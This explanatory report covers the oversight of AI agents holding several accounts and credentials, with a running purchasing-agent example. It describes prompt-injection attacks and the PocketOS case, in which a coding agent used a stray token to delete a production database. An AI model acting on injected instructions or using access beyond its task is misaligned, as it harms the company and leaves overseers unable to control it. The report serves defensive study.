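# Overseeing AI agents that hold several accounts, permissions or tool credentials

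## How an agent comes to hold several accounts and credentials

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools. Besides producing text as a chatbot does, it can send emails, place orders or delete files. Company systems require an agent to log in, as they do employees, so whoever sets it up gives it accounts and keys. An agent that works across several systems therefore ends up holding several of these.

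Overseeing such an agent means knowing what it can do with all the access it holds, watching what it does, and being able to stop it. The overseer may be a person, an organisation or another piece of software. This is hard mainly because companies grant access one system at a time. A different person may approve access to each system, many copies of the agent may run at once, and no one has to review all of the agent's access together.

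An AI agent that does a company's purchasing might read suppliers' quotes in a mailbox, place orders on a supplier's website, pay invoices and file the paperwork on a document drive. The example is invented, but real agents are similar. In a video that accompanies Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials*, Roy Katmor, chief executive of Orchid, describes an agent that onboards new staff and connects to HR, payroll, ticketing and internal applications. Each of those connections uses a token, a key, a service account or a login borrowed from an employee.

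### Tools, instances and principals

A tool is a function that the model can request, such as sending a message or querying a database. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that many tools are thin wrappers around an API (application programming interface), through which other programs use a service. The software around the model gives it a list of tools with descriptions. The model writes a structured request that names one of them and fills in the details. The software makes the call and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step.

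One consequence is that a single action can involve several parties. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the user who requested the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. They also cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools.

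An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and its own context (the text it is working from). The company might start fifty instances of its purchasing agent one morning, each with a different pile of invoices. It has to label them to tell them apart afterwards. The same prompt can lead to materially different actions on successive runs, so, as *AI Identity* (2026) notes, nobody can identify an instance from its behaviour.

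The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The purchasing agent's principal is the company. Security writers often use the word more broadly. Surapani and colleagues, for example, count five layers of principals: the human user, the deploying organisation, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. In the narrower sense, a sub-agent or tool is never a principal, because the work is not done for it.

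### Identity, credential and authority

An agent's identity, the credentials it presents and what it can do are separate matters, though people tend to lump them together as "access". *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains separate questions about identifying an agent, authenticating it (checking that it is what it claims to be) and authorizing it (deciding what it may do).

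An account is a service's standing record of someone or something that uses it, and an agent may use an account in its own name or somebody else's. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three levels at which a company can fix an identity: the user, the individual agent, or a single task, which gets its own short-lived identity. The finer the level, the more an overseer can learn from a record of who did what.

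A credential is a secret or signed token, such as a password, an API key or an access token, that a service accepts as proof of the right to act. It doesn't necessarily prove who is acting. An API key, for example, is a fixed string that a program sends with its requests, and NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that any person or service that obtains the string can call the API. A company that sees its key in use therefore can't tell from the key alone who is using it.

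Each credential has a scope, the set of actions and resources it covers, which can be far wider than the job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority at a given moment as the set of operations on resources that it can cause the system to perform, directly or through any credential or tool server in its reach. The paper's example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects in repositories. One common type of token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in a single repository, the assistant needs only two tools, both read-only.

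SC Media's *Think of identity dark matter as a containment challenge* gives the example of an agent that is assigned to summarise invoices but may run on an account that can also change payment details. The assignment does not limit what the account can do, so even an accurate description of an agent's job is poor evidence of its permissions.

### Six ways of getting access

The tidiest arrangement is to give the agent its own account and credentials and a named human owner, as Microsoft recommends in its guidance on agents. Most companies don't seem to do this. Postman, which makes software for working with APIs, surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives and found that only about a third of companies had given each agent its own identity, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026).

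More often an employee gives the agent some of their own access by connecting a new AI tool and clicking "allow" on a consent screen. The tool then receives a token for that employee's email, files or messages. The token works until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026), which reports data from Nudge Security's customers, describes an agent that a sales manager builds inside a customer database. The agent can reach whatever the manager can, and the logs record its actions under the manager's name, so an investigator can't easily tell them from the manager's own.

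An agent that borrows a human login can pass for that person altogether. This happens when the person hands over a password or runs the agent on a laptop under their own user account. The agent also gains all the access the person has gathered over the years, including access unrelated to its task, as Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) observes. Help Net Security's *99% of repository access tokens never expire* (2026) reports that, in BlueFlag Security's data on software teams, the average developer had never used 61% of their permissions. A coding assistant that works under a developer's identity inherits those unused permissions too.

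An agent may also use a shared service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Companies have used these accounts for decades to let one system talk to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists developers' bad habits with them: creating long-lived credentials, embedding them in configuration files, attaching standing permissions and never reviewing them. It argues that agents make the problem worse because they choose their actions from inputs the developer never saw and can pass work on to other agents. In Postman's survey, three in ten respondents let agents log in with the same credentials as any other API client. If one of those agents tries to access data it shouldn't have, the company has no separate identity to disable.

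Better-organised companies are not obviously safer in how they handle agents' credentials. Among companies that design their APIs before the software around them, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, against 23.0% of companies that don't work that way at all. Help Net Security attributes the gap to the better-organised companies running many more agents. Postman's researchers caution that the survey shows only correlation.

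Sometimes an agent gains access that nobody granted, by finding a working key in its environment. In 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task. It used another token, which it had found in a file unrelated to the task, and deleted the company's production database and backups. The founder, Jer Crane, had created that token to manage web domains and says he didn't know it could delete data, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent* reports that the hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions can be undone for 48 hours. Most of the detail about the incident comes from Crane's own account. The agent's written "confession" is weak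 evidence of why it acted, since a model asked to explain itself will produce an explanation whether or not it is accurate. Crane never approved giving an agent the power to delete his customers' records, but the agent had that power for as long as the token was in that file.

Stray keys are common enough to worry about. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 live secrets, including database passwords and administrator keys for cloud services, in publicly visible settings files left by one coding agent. Others were in agents' memory files and chat transcripts. Agents routinely read such files as they work.

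The last way an agent can get access is from another agent. An agent with a large task may split it up and start sub-agents, each of which needs some access of its own. A sub-agent that only has to summarise documents should not inherit the right to change them, but Surapani and colleagues find that agents often pass on access without explicitly narrowing it. The sub-agent may also receive only part of the original instructions, and then call a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user it is working for. This can create what security researchers call a confused deputy, an intermediary that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

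Much of the survey evidence above comes from companies that sell security products, and some of it covers only their own customers. It is good evidence that these practices are common, but it is less reliable for estimating exactly how common they are.

### The life of an access token

Tokens are the standard alternative to sharing a password, and people tend to assume that they expire. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), an internet standard older than any of these agents, sets the rules for most tokens. Under the older practice that OAuth replaces, users gave an outside program their password so that it could fetch something from their account. The program stored the password and had access to the whole account. The user could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other program as well.

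OAuth puts a third party, the authorization server, between the two. For the purchasing agent's mailbox, that server would be the company's own login system, and the sequence would run like this:

1. The agent's software asks for permission to use the mailbox. It sends the request by way of the authorization server.
2. The manager in charge of the mailbox logs in to that server directly, so the agent never sees a password, and approves the request. The server gives the agent's software a record of the approval, the authorization grant.
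3. The software identifies itself to the authorization server and presents the grant.
4. The server checks both and issues an access token, a string of characters that stands for a particular scope and a particular length of time.
5. The software presents the token to the mail server. The mail server checks that the token is valid and hands over the messages.
6. When the time runs out, the mail server rejects the token and returns an error.

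The agent's access may not end there, because at step 4 the authorization server may also have issued a refresh token, which the software can exchange for a new access token of the same or narrower scope. The manager who clicked "allow" plays no part in that exchange. A short-lived access token with a refresh token can therefore give the agent long-lived access. The standard also lets a program obtain a token on its own behalf, without any user, under an arrangement made beforehand. This suits an agent with its own account.

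Even a token that works as designed carries little information about the job. A scope such as `email.send` lets the holder send email but, as Surapani and colleagues point out, does not specify to whom, about what or for which task. Like an API key, an ordinary token also works for anyone who presents it.

Many tokens never go through the sixth step. Help Net Security reports that, of the repository tokens BlueFlag measured, 99% had no expiry date, 84% allowed changes to code, and 47% had gone unused for more than 90 days without anyone revoking them. It also reports that in a survey by another security company, Delinea, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended.

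### Four arrangements

The way credentials are distributed among agents and principals determines what an overseer will miss. There are four basic arrangements, and the purchasing department could have all of them at once.

| Arrangement | In the purchasing department | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with many credentials | One agent reads mail, orders and pays | The total: each approver sees a single credential |
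| Many instances sharing one credential | Fifty copies pay invoices with the same key | Which copy made a given payment |
| Many agents serving one principal | Separate agents for supplies, travel and advertising spend the same company's money | What the company has promised or spent altogether |
| One agent serving many principals | Several subsidiaries send their requests to one agent | On whose behalf, and with whose permission, it took an action |

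The third arrangement develops gradually, without companies noticing. Among organisations in Nudge Security's data with at least one agent, the median had seven agents and about 44% had more than ten. Help Net Security reports that more than half ran their agents on two or more platforms, each with its own admin console and permission scheme.

The fourth way, sharing one agent among several people, has the least technical support. OAuth's designers built it for one user granting access to one program. An agent in a team's chat channel may take instructions from a dozen people with different permissions, and all of them can read whatever it writes there. South surveyed the field in late 2025 and found no popular protocol that supported an agent shared in this way.

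### Four approvals for one purchasing agent

The purchasing agent acquired its credentials over a few months. First, the office manager clicked "allow" to give it a token for the purchasing mailbox, so it could read and answer quotes. The head of procurement then opened an account in the agent's name on the supplier portal, where it compares prices and places orders. The finance manager supplied an API key for the payments system, intended for settling invoices, and every instance of the agent uses the same key. Finally, the IT manager gave the agent access to a service account that can read and write on the document drive, where the company keeps its contracts and supplier records.

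Each of these decisions was sensible, and each manager could explain their own. Microsoft describes the same pattern in an example where one agent can reach a company's email, files, support tickets and source code. Someone who reviews any one of those connections sees little to worry about, but the agent can combine them to match data from different systems and do things that nobody approved as a package. An agent's combined authority is everything it can do by using all its credentials together, in any order, and none of the four managers was asked to approve that.

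The office manager knows about the agent's access to the mail, the head of procurement about the orders, the finance manager about the payments and the IT manager about the drive, but probably none of them knows everything the agent can do, and no one else is likely to keep track. Fewer than a quarter of the companies in Postman's survey keep a list of the agents they run, Help Net Security reports. Formal approval may not help much either. According to Katmor's account for Help Net Security, companies approve the agent and the platform they built it on, but the usual review doesn't cover the accounts behind its connections.

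## When separately approved permissions combine

An agent can use the result of one permission as the starting point for another, so the purchasing agent can do more than its four approvers agreed to. Carefully reviewing each permission on its own won't prevent this, because two permissions that are harmless alone may be dangerous together.

### Paying a supplier that doesn't exist

Suppose the company's payments system pays only suppliers listed in the company's records, which are stored on the document drive. The finance manager relied on this check when giving the agent the payments key. With the key alone, the agent might overpay a real supplier or pay it twice, and the company could ask for its money back.

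The IT manager gave the agent a service account for the document drive and worried mainly that it might overwrite a contract. The account also lets the agent add a record for a supplier that doesn't exist. On its own this would do little harm, since nobody can move money through the drive.

An agent with both permissions can do the following:

1. It writes a record for a new supplier, including a bank account number.
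2. It files an invoice from that supplier.
3. It asks the payments system to pay the invoice.
4. The payments system finds the supplier in the records and sends the money.

Every step falls within a permission that a manager approved, and no check fails. The finance manager's safeguard worked only as long as the payer couldn't edit the supplier records. The IT manager removed that condition without knowing anyone depended on it. The mailbox token adds to the problem, because if a colleague emails the purchasing department to ask about the new supplier, the agent may reply.

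Even an honest agent could combine its permissions in a harmful way. A fraudster could email an invoice from a made-up firm, and an agent whose job is to get invoices paid might create the missing record for the firm so that the payment goes through.

Pathlock's *Enterprises Are Handing AI Agents Financial Workflows, While More Than Half Can't* (2026), a release from a company that sells controls for business software, reports that 38% of organisations let agents create and modify business records and 28% let them approve transactions. The two groups may not overlap, so we can't tell from these figures how many agents could create a supplier record and then approve a payment to that supplier.

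### Why reviewing permissions one at a time fails

R(a) is everything an agent can do with permission a alone, and R(a, b) is everything it can do with a and b together. A reviewer who considers the permissions separately checks R(a) and R(b) and finds nothing unacceptable in either. But the agent's combined authority is R(a, b), which includes everything in R(a) and R(b) and may include more. For example, paying an invented supplier is in R(a, b) but not in R(a) or R(b). An overseer needs to know the most the agent can do, and separate reviews establish only a minimum.

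Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of permissions grows. A set of n permissions has 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more, which is 11 for the purchasing agent's four credentials and 1,013 for an agent with ten. An easier method is to list the outcomes the company most wants to prevent and then identify which permissions would together produce each one, though whoever does this still needs to see all of the agent's permissions.

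An agent's permissions can also change over time. Nordic APIs' *How to Manage Privilege Drift in Multi-Agent Systems* gives a hypothetical example, credited to the author Ken Huang, of an agent that writes quarterly audit reports. The agent starts with permission to read financial data, read cloud costs and write a summary. Its developers then add one permission a month for three months, letting it read staff pay, then read from a tax-filing service, then send email. Each addition has a sensible purpose, but together they let the agent email employees' pay and tax records to anyone.

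Whoever approved email in the third month was probably thinking about sending the finished report to the finance chief. To see the danger, they would have had to review the approvals from the previous two months, both of which were sound at the time. The article then describes four more hypothetical agents in the same company whose permissions grow in the same way. The sum of the five agents' permission counts rises from 13 to 47 in three months, and all five can send email by the end.

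Permissions can combine across instances as well. One copy of the purchasing agent might create the supplier on Monday and another might pay it on Thursday, so a reviewer who read either copy's work would see an ordinary task. (Spending can also add up across many small orders that are each within limits, which is a related problem.)

### Four older ideas

Several problems of this kind had names in computer security long before AI agents existed. People often use the names loosely, but they describe different failures, and a fix for one may have no effect on another.

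**Least privilege** comes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Under this rule, the purchasing agent would lose its unneeded ability to edit every contract on the drive.

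Least privilege doesn't necessarily prevent the invented supplier, though. If the company defines the agent's job as signing up suppliers and paying them, the job requires both permissions and the agent satisfies the rule. The fault is in how the company defined the job. The rule is also harder to apply to agents. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict at deployment. One response is to grant permissions for one task at a time.

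**Separation of duties** addresses the problem of the invented supplier. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses worry less about secrecy than about fraud and error, which they guard against by dividing a process among several people. In their purchasing example, different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise payment. Someone who could do all four could pay a fictitious company for goods that never arrive, and the books would still balance.

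In Clark and Wilson's model, someone has to certify the whole list of who may run which procedure on which data. This is the right place for the check, because a reviewer can spot a conflict between two entries even if each looks fine on its own. Many companies apply this sort of check to employees. It can miss conflicts between an agent's permissions if they are held in several systems under several names.

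What counts as a separate person is less clear when the workers are agents. Clark and Wilson accepted that separation fails if the people involved conspire, and they relied on conspiracy being difficult. Two instances of one agent running on the same model can fail together without conspiring, because a forged invoice that misleads the instance creating suppliers may well mislead the instance approving payments too. A second agent is probably a weaker check than a second person, though better than none if it has different information.

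**The confused deputy** problem can arise with a single permission. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. The compiler used its own authority to carry out the customer's request, and had no way to specify to the operating system whose authority should apply.

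The equivalent for the purchasing agent is an email from a supplier requesting a change to its bank details. The sender can't edit the company's records, but the agent can. If the agent makes the change without checking, whoever wrote the email has used the agent's authority to edit those records.

Delegation between agents makes this easier to miss. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of Token Security, describes a hypothetical support desk where one agent reads incoming tickets and another can reset any customer's password. A ticket asks for a reset of an administrator's account. The first agent passes on the request, and the second carries it out because the request came from a trusted internal source. Neither checks that the sender owns the account, though each behaves correctly on its own. Apelblat doesn't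 use Hardy's term, but it fits the case well.

**Aggregation** occurs when records that are harmless separately become sensitive once combined. It can happen even if the agent changes nothing. For example, a cancelled cleaning contract and a quote for removal vans for the same office are both routine documents. An agent that has read both might tell an employee who asks about the office that the company seems to be closing it.

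Access rules normally attach to documents, and the agent's answer is a new document that nobody has classified. In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask "how do we determine sensitivity levels of data when aggregated by an agent" if the agent gains new tools and resources. They also ask how to decide whether the user may see the combined response, but they answer neither question. Checking that the employee may open each source isn't enough, since the employee in the example above may have been free to read both.

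### Two rules of thumb from 2025

In 2025 two proposals tried to make dangerous combinations easy to spot. Both deal mainly with prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it reads, such as an email or web page, as if they came from its principal.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", published *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* in June 2025. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's text, collect private data as the text instructs, and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Willison warned that MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, encourages people to mix tools from different makers, so a user can assemble the trifecta without noticing.

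Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, builds on Willison's idea and covers more than theft. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, Meta recommends that it be supervised, for example by having a person approve its actions.

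The table applies both rules to variations on the purchasing agent.

| Version of the agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Could it pay an invented supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the four managers set it up | Present | All three properties, so it needs supervision | Yes |
| Reads mail and pays, but can't send messages or use the supplier portal | Absent, because it can't send data out | All three properties, so it needs supervision | Yes |
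| Works only from text that employees have written | Absent, because there is no untrusted content | Two properties, so it may run alone | Yes |
| Pays suppliers, but only an employee can add or change them | Present | All three properties, so it needs supervision | Not by itself |

Both rules flag the agent the managers set up, which none of the four separate reviews did. They are also easy to apply, since a reviewer answers only three questions about the whole agent. But Willison's rule is about stolen data, so a company could satisfy it by blocking outgoing messages without fixing the payment problem.

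Meta's rule covers that version, but whether its remedy works depends on what the supervisor checks. A manager who approves a payment after confirming that the supplier is in the records will approve this one, because the agent added the supplier to the records. The manager needs evidence from another source, such as a call to a phone number that the agent didn't supply. The rule also allows the version that works only from employees' text, although that agent could still pay an invented supplier by mistake or because a dishonest employee told it to.

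Willison also objected that Meta's version lets an agent both read untrusted input and change things, a combination that may do harm even without access to anything sensitive. The rule's focus on a single session leaves another gap. One instance might read outside mail and add supplier records, and another might later read those records and make payments. If the company treats its own records as trustworthy, each session could satisfy the rule while the two together carry out the fraud.

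These rules are a useful first screen against prompt injection. Separation of duties is still necessary because it is the only measure here that prevents the agent from paying a supplier it created, whatever the reason.

### Three surveys from companies that sell identity products

In 2026, 1Password, Delinea and Token Security each published figures on agents with more access than anyone intended. All three sell products for managing identities and access, so they benefit from alarming results.

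*1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports that agents access unapproved data at 41% of organisations. 1Password surveyed 1,000 full-time employees online between 26 May and 3 June, all at US firms with at least 250 staff, half in IT or security and half in development or engineering. Atwell's chart compares the types of data agents are allowed to access with the types they can access in practice, and the second figure is roughly double the first in every category. The chart measures what agents can reach, not what they have read. It also relies on employees' impressions, and Atwell concedes that no one can offer more than a best guess about which systems agents are using.

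For its *2026 Identity Security Report*, Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders in eight countries, at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 employees. Over the previous year, 87% had confirmed or suspected at least one case of an AI tool or agent reaching sensitive data that it wasn't meant to use. About three-quarters of that group had confirmed it, according to Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles*, which would be roughly 65% of the whole sample.

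Delinea's results also suggest that many permissions never had an approver. In a parallel survey of 2,250 employees outside IT, 76% said they had bypassed the required approval process for using AI. Clubic reports that 34% of the IT leaders said the most recent grant of access to an AI tool came from a business team without oversight or from an employee without formal approval.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The survey found that 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year and that 65% had experienced at least one incident related to agents. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of organisations require human approval for the action, and only 11% block it automatically.

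1Password's 41% and Delinea's 87% differ at least partly because the surveys measured different things. 1Password compared the types of data agents are allowed to reach with the types they can reach. Delinea asked whether a tool had overstepped its limits at any time in a year, and it counted suspected cases. It also surveyed only organisations that use AI. It wouldn't be safe to average the two figures or to treat either as an incident rate.

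More importantly, all these headline questions concern agents that exceed what someone approved. The purchasing agent that pays an invented supplier stays within the scope of each credential, so a manager could truthfully report no violation. The surveys are reasonable evidence that companies lose track of individual permissions, but they provide little evidence of how often approved permissions combine to cause harm.

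A separate, more relevant survey by Delinea (2026), for its *2026 Application Access Governance Report*, covered 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders in the US and UK. Only 46% said their organisations continuously monitor and manage the access risk that accumulates across applications. Of the 1,000, 879 used AI tools or agents in critical business applications. Delinea says a sizable share of organisations reported AI-related conflicts in separation of duties over the past year.

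For *The Agentic Pulse*, Token Security examined its customers' systems instead of surveying people. It found that 9.8% of agents running on employees' own computers used three or more distinct identities. Token doesn't say how many agents it examined, and its customers may not be typical, but agents with many identities seem to be a minority on employees' machines. The other 90% aren't necessarily safe, because a single identity can carry broad permissions.

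### Is an agent safe if it has only its user's rights?

Many companies deal with excess access by limiting an agent to the permissions of the employee who launched it. They reason that if the employee can already open a file or pay an invoice, the company has accepted that risk and the agent adds nothing to it. Clubic reports that this arrangement was used in half of cases in Delinea's survey.

The reasoning is partly right, because an agent confined to one user's rights has no more authority than that user. If the company lets one employee create suppliers and another pay invoices, an agent that works for one of them can't do both. The purchasing agent is worse in this respect, because its access comes from four managers and probably exceeds what any one of them has. But risk also depends on how likely each possible action is and whether anyone can stop it in time.

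People don't use most of their surplus access, often because they don't know they have it, but an agent may try it. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, head of security at the data company Immuta, argues that agents can do a task in ways that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. He thinks companies should trust an agent less than the person who uses it.

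Agents also act faster than overseers notice. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups took nine seconds, according to Clubic. In Delinea's survey, 55% of organisations took a day or longer to catch an agent acting outside its scope. If an employee had made the same mistake by hand, they and their colleagues would probably have had more time to notice it.

Untrusted input is a more fundamental problem for the argument, because the company trusted the employee's judgement along with their access, and an agent may use that access on instructions from a stranger. In 1Password's survey, 47% of developers agreed that one of their agents had taken an unintended action after following instructions in untrusted content. Atwell quotes Jason Meller, a security strategist at 1Password, as saying that models in 1Password's own tests recognised phishing almost perfectly but did not stop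 mid-task when they did. If that holds more widely, an agent's ability to identify a fraudulent email is poor evidence that it won't act on one.

The argument fails altogether when several people use the same agent, because no single user's rights can serve as the limit. Scott gives the example of an agent shared by employees with different permissions. If the company gives the agent every permission that any of them has, each employee can use the others' access through it. If the company gives it only the permissions they all share, the agent may be unable to do its job. Switching permissions according to who is asking is better, but the agent may still remember what it read for one person when it answers the next.

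Shared agents of this kind are already common in Token Security's data, where 28.8% of the chatbots with access to company systems were open to everyone in the organisation. Token gives the example of a sales manager who builds a chatbot with an administrator's key to the customer database and shares the chatbot with the whole sales team, some of whom may not know what key it uses. Similarly, if the employee who adds suppliers and the employee who approves payments both start using one agent that holds both sets of rights, the company has recombined two duties it had deliberately separated.

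## Commitments that add up across agents

Limiting each agent's permissions doesn't limit what many agents do in total. If fifty agents are each allowed to place one sensible order, together they can place fifty, and the company has to pay for all of them. Revoking the permissions afterwards doesn't cancel the orders.

A commitment is an action that leaves the principal owing, exposed or bound after the agent has finished. Signing an order, promising a supplier a year's business and deleting a file are all commitments. A permission is different because the company can withdraw it. If the finance manager cancels the purchasing agent's payments key at noon, the agent can't make any more payments, but those it made that morning have already gone out.

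Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, give a hypothetical example in which a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, which takes several days, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A second check just before signing would have prevented this. After signing, the company's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

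Commitments vary in how far the company can undo them. Cancelling a draft order may cost nothing, while getting out of a signed long-term contract may cost a large part of its value. Even deleted data can sometimes be recovered, as PocketOS's was.

It isn't always clear from an agent's messages whether it has made a commitment. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) separates three questions about an accepted offer: which exact version of the terms the agent accepted, whether the company had authorised it to do so, and whether the company had set the money aside. For example, an agent may have permission to spend $50,000 that other agents have already spent. In the paper's design, the buyer's acceptance refers to one exact version of the offer, and the seller's confirmation refers to that acceptance, so a check on an earlier version can't be mistaken for a check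 on the final one. Whether a court would hold the company to the deal is a separate question.

### Totals that exceed a limit

The simplest problem is a total that exceeds a limit. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 on a single purchase and $250 in a day. It makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each is within the single-purchase limit, but together they cost $270, which exceeds the daily limit.

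A check that covers only one purchase can't catch this, however accurate it is, because catching it requires information about the other two. For a single agent, a running total for the day is an easy fix. With many agents, that total has to be shared. If fifty instances each counted only their own spending against the $250 limit, they could spend $12,500 in total without any of them exceeding it.

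A company also has to check the total again whenever it changes. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 of past losses. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but the insurer issues the quote automatically without repeating the check. These examples are constructed, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

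### Promises that conflict

Two commitments can also be incompatible even if both are small. One instance of the purchasing agent might promise a supplier all of the company's paper orders for a year, while another instance orders paper from another supplier. Both commitments might be well within budget, so a spending limit wouldn't detect the conflict.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how two agents' separate tasks combined badly on a live computing cluster. A faulty update had left three services running bad software. One agent had to find and repair every affected service, and another had to prepare a trial copy of one of them for later release. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second made its copy before the first had repaired the original. Both reported success, leaving a copy of the bad software waiting to receive customers'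 traffic. The first agent saw the new copy in its final check but decided it was outside the assignment. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up with working software.

A further test used ten tasks designed to make agents interfere with each other. Agents working without coordination passed 13% of trials. The tasks were chosen for their conflicts, so this isn't an estimate of how often ordinary agents fail.

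Databases have long had ways to handle such conflicts, but these work poorly for agents, which may take minutes between actions. One method locks whatever an agent is using until it finishes. In the tests, this was only 4% faster than running the agents one at a time, and agents often waited for each other indefinitely. Another lets every agent proceed and restarts any whose work conflicts with another's. This was slower than running them one at a time and used 83% more tokens (the units of text that models process).

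CoAgent instead notifies an agent when another agent changes something the first one relied on, and the first agent decides which of its actions to redo. The software can also reverse actions that happened in the wrong order. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, and nearly as accurate. But it depends on the agent's judgement, which was wrong in 5% of trials with a cheap model. It also needs a way to reverse each action, and there may be none for a promise that an agent has already emailed to a supplier.

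*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes a conflict in which one coding agent deletes a definition because nothing seems to use it, while another adds code that does. It argues that a system that detects such a conflict must also reconsider every decision based on it. If the company cancels one of its two paper contracts, for example, it should check whether another instance has rented storage for the paper.

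### One purchase split into many

Splitting means dividing a purchase that would need approval into smaller ones that don't. An agent with a cap of $50,000 per order could buy $150,000 of equipment in three orders. Someone, or some agent, intended the total from the start, but the purchasing records may look the same as those for three unrelated orders.

People also seem to split purchases to stay under a threshold. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) examines public purchasing in Colombia, where contracts above a certain value must go through a more demanding tender. It counts purchases related to those just below the threshold, meaning purchases of similar products by the same public body within 45 days. Purchases just below the threshold were 0.6 percentage points more likely than other small purchases to have a related purchase from the same supplier, against a base rate of 2%. This suggests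 that some splitting happens, but it explains little of the excess of purchases just under the threshold.

Officials can also award a contract below the threshold and enlarge it afterwards. Of the contracts just below the threshold, 48.9% later received additions, compared with 44.1% of those just above it. A company that looks only for split orders could miss orders that grow after approval.

### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

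The most detailed test of how commitments add up across agents is a simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026). Its agents are simple programs that propose orders at random, not AI models.

The imaginary company has fifty purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000, and there is a limit on how often it can order. The company accepts up to $250,000 of exposure per trading day, where exposure is the part of an order's value that it couldn't recover. A typical order is $15,000, and the company can recover 75% of an order on average, so a typical order adds $3,750 of exposure.

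The simulation divides the day into 1,000 steps, called ticks. On a normal tick, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order, or about 25 orders a day for the whole company. Then a supplier's price alert makes it sensible for every agent to buy immediately, and each agent's chance of proposing an order rises to 5% per tick for 50 ticks.

A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, shows why this is a problem:

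- 50 agents × 50 ticks × 5% = 125 proposed orders
- 125 orders × $15,000 = $1.875 million
- A quarter of that, the part the company can't recover, is about $469,000
- $469,000 is 1.9 times the $250,000 limit

Routine orders outside the burst add about $89,000, bringing the total to 2.2 times the limit. Some orders are much larger than $15,000, so the true average should be even higher.

In the simulation, the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, although every order passed its own checks. The company's commitments averaged 2.4 times the limit.

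Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then changed the number of agents while keeping the limit at $250,000. Ten agents stayed within it, 200 exceeded it by 9.7 times on average, and 1,000 exceeded it by 48 times. The last figure is less surprising than it sounds, because 1,000 agents produced twenty times the exposure of fifty, in proportion to their number. The result for fifty agents is more useful, since a company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably have set a higher limit.

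Many agents could plausibly buy at the same moment. Reid and colleagues point out that agents watching the same prices can switch suppliers together without communicating. Agents may also make the same mistake at once, even if they are built on different models. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. We can't infer the size of a real burst from this, and the 5% in the simulation is an assumption.

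### How a shared ledger works

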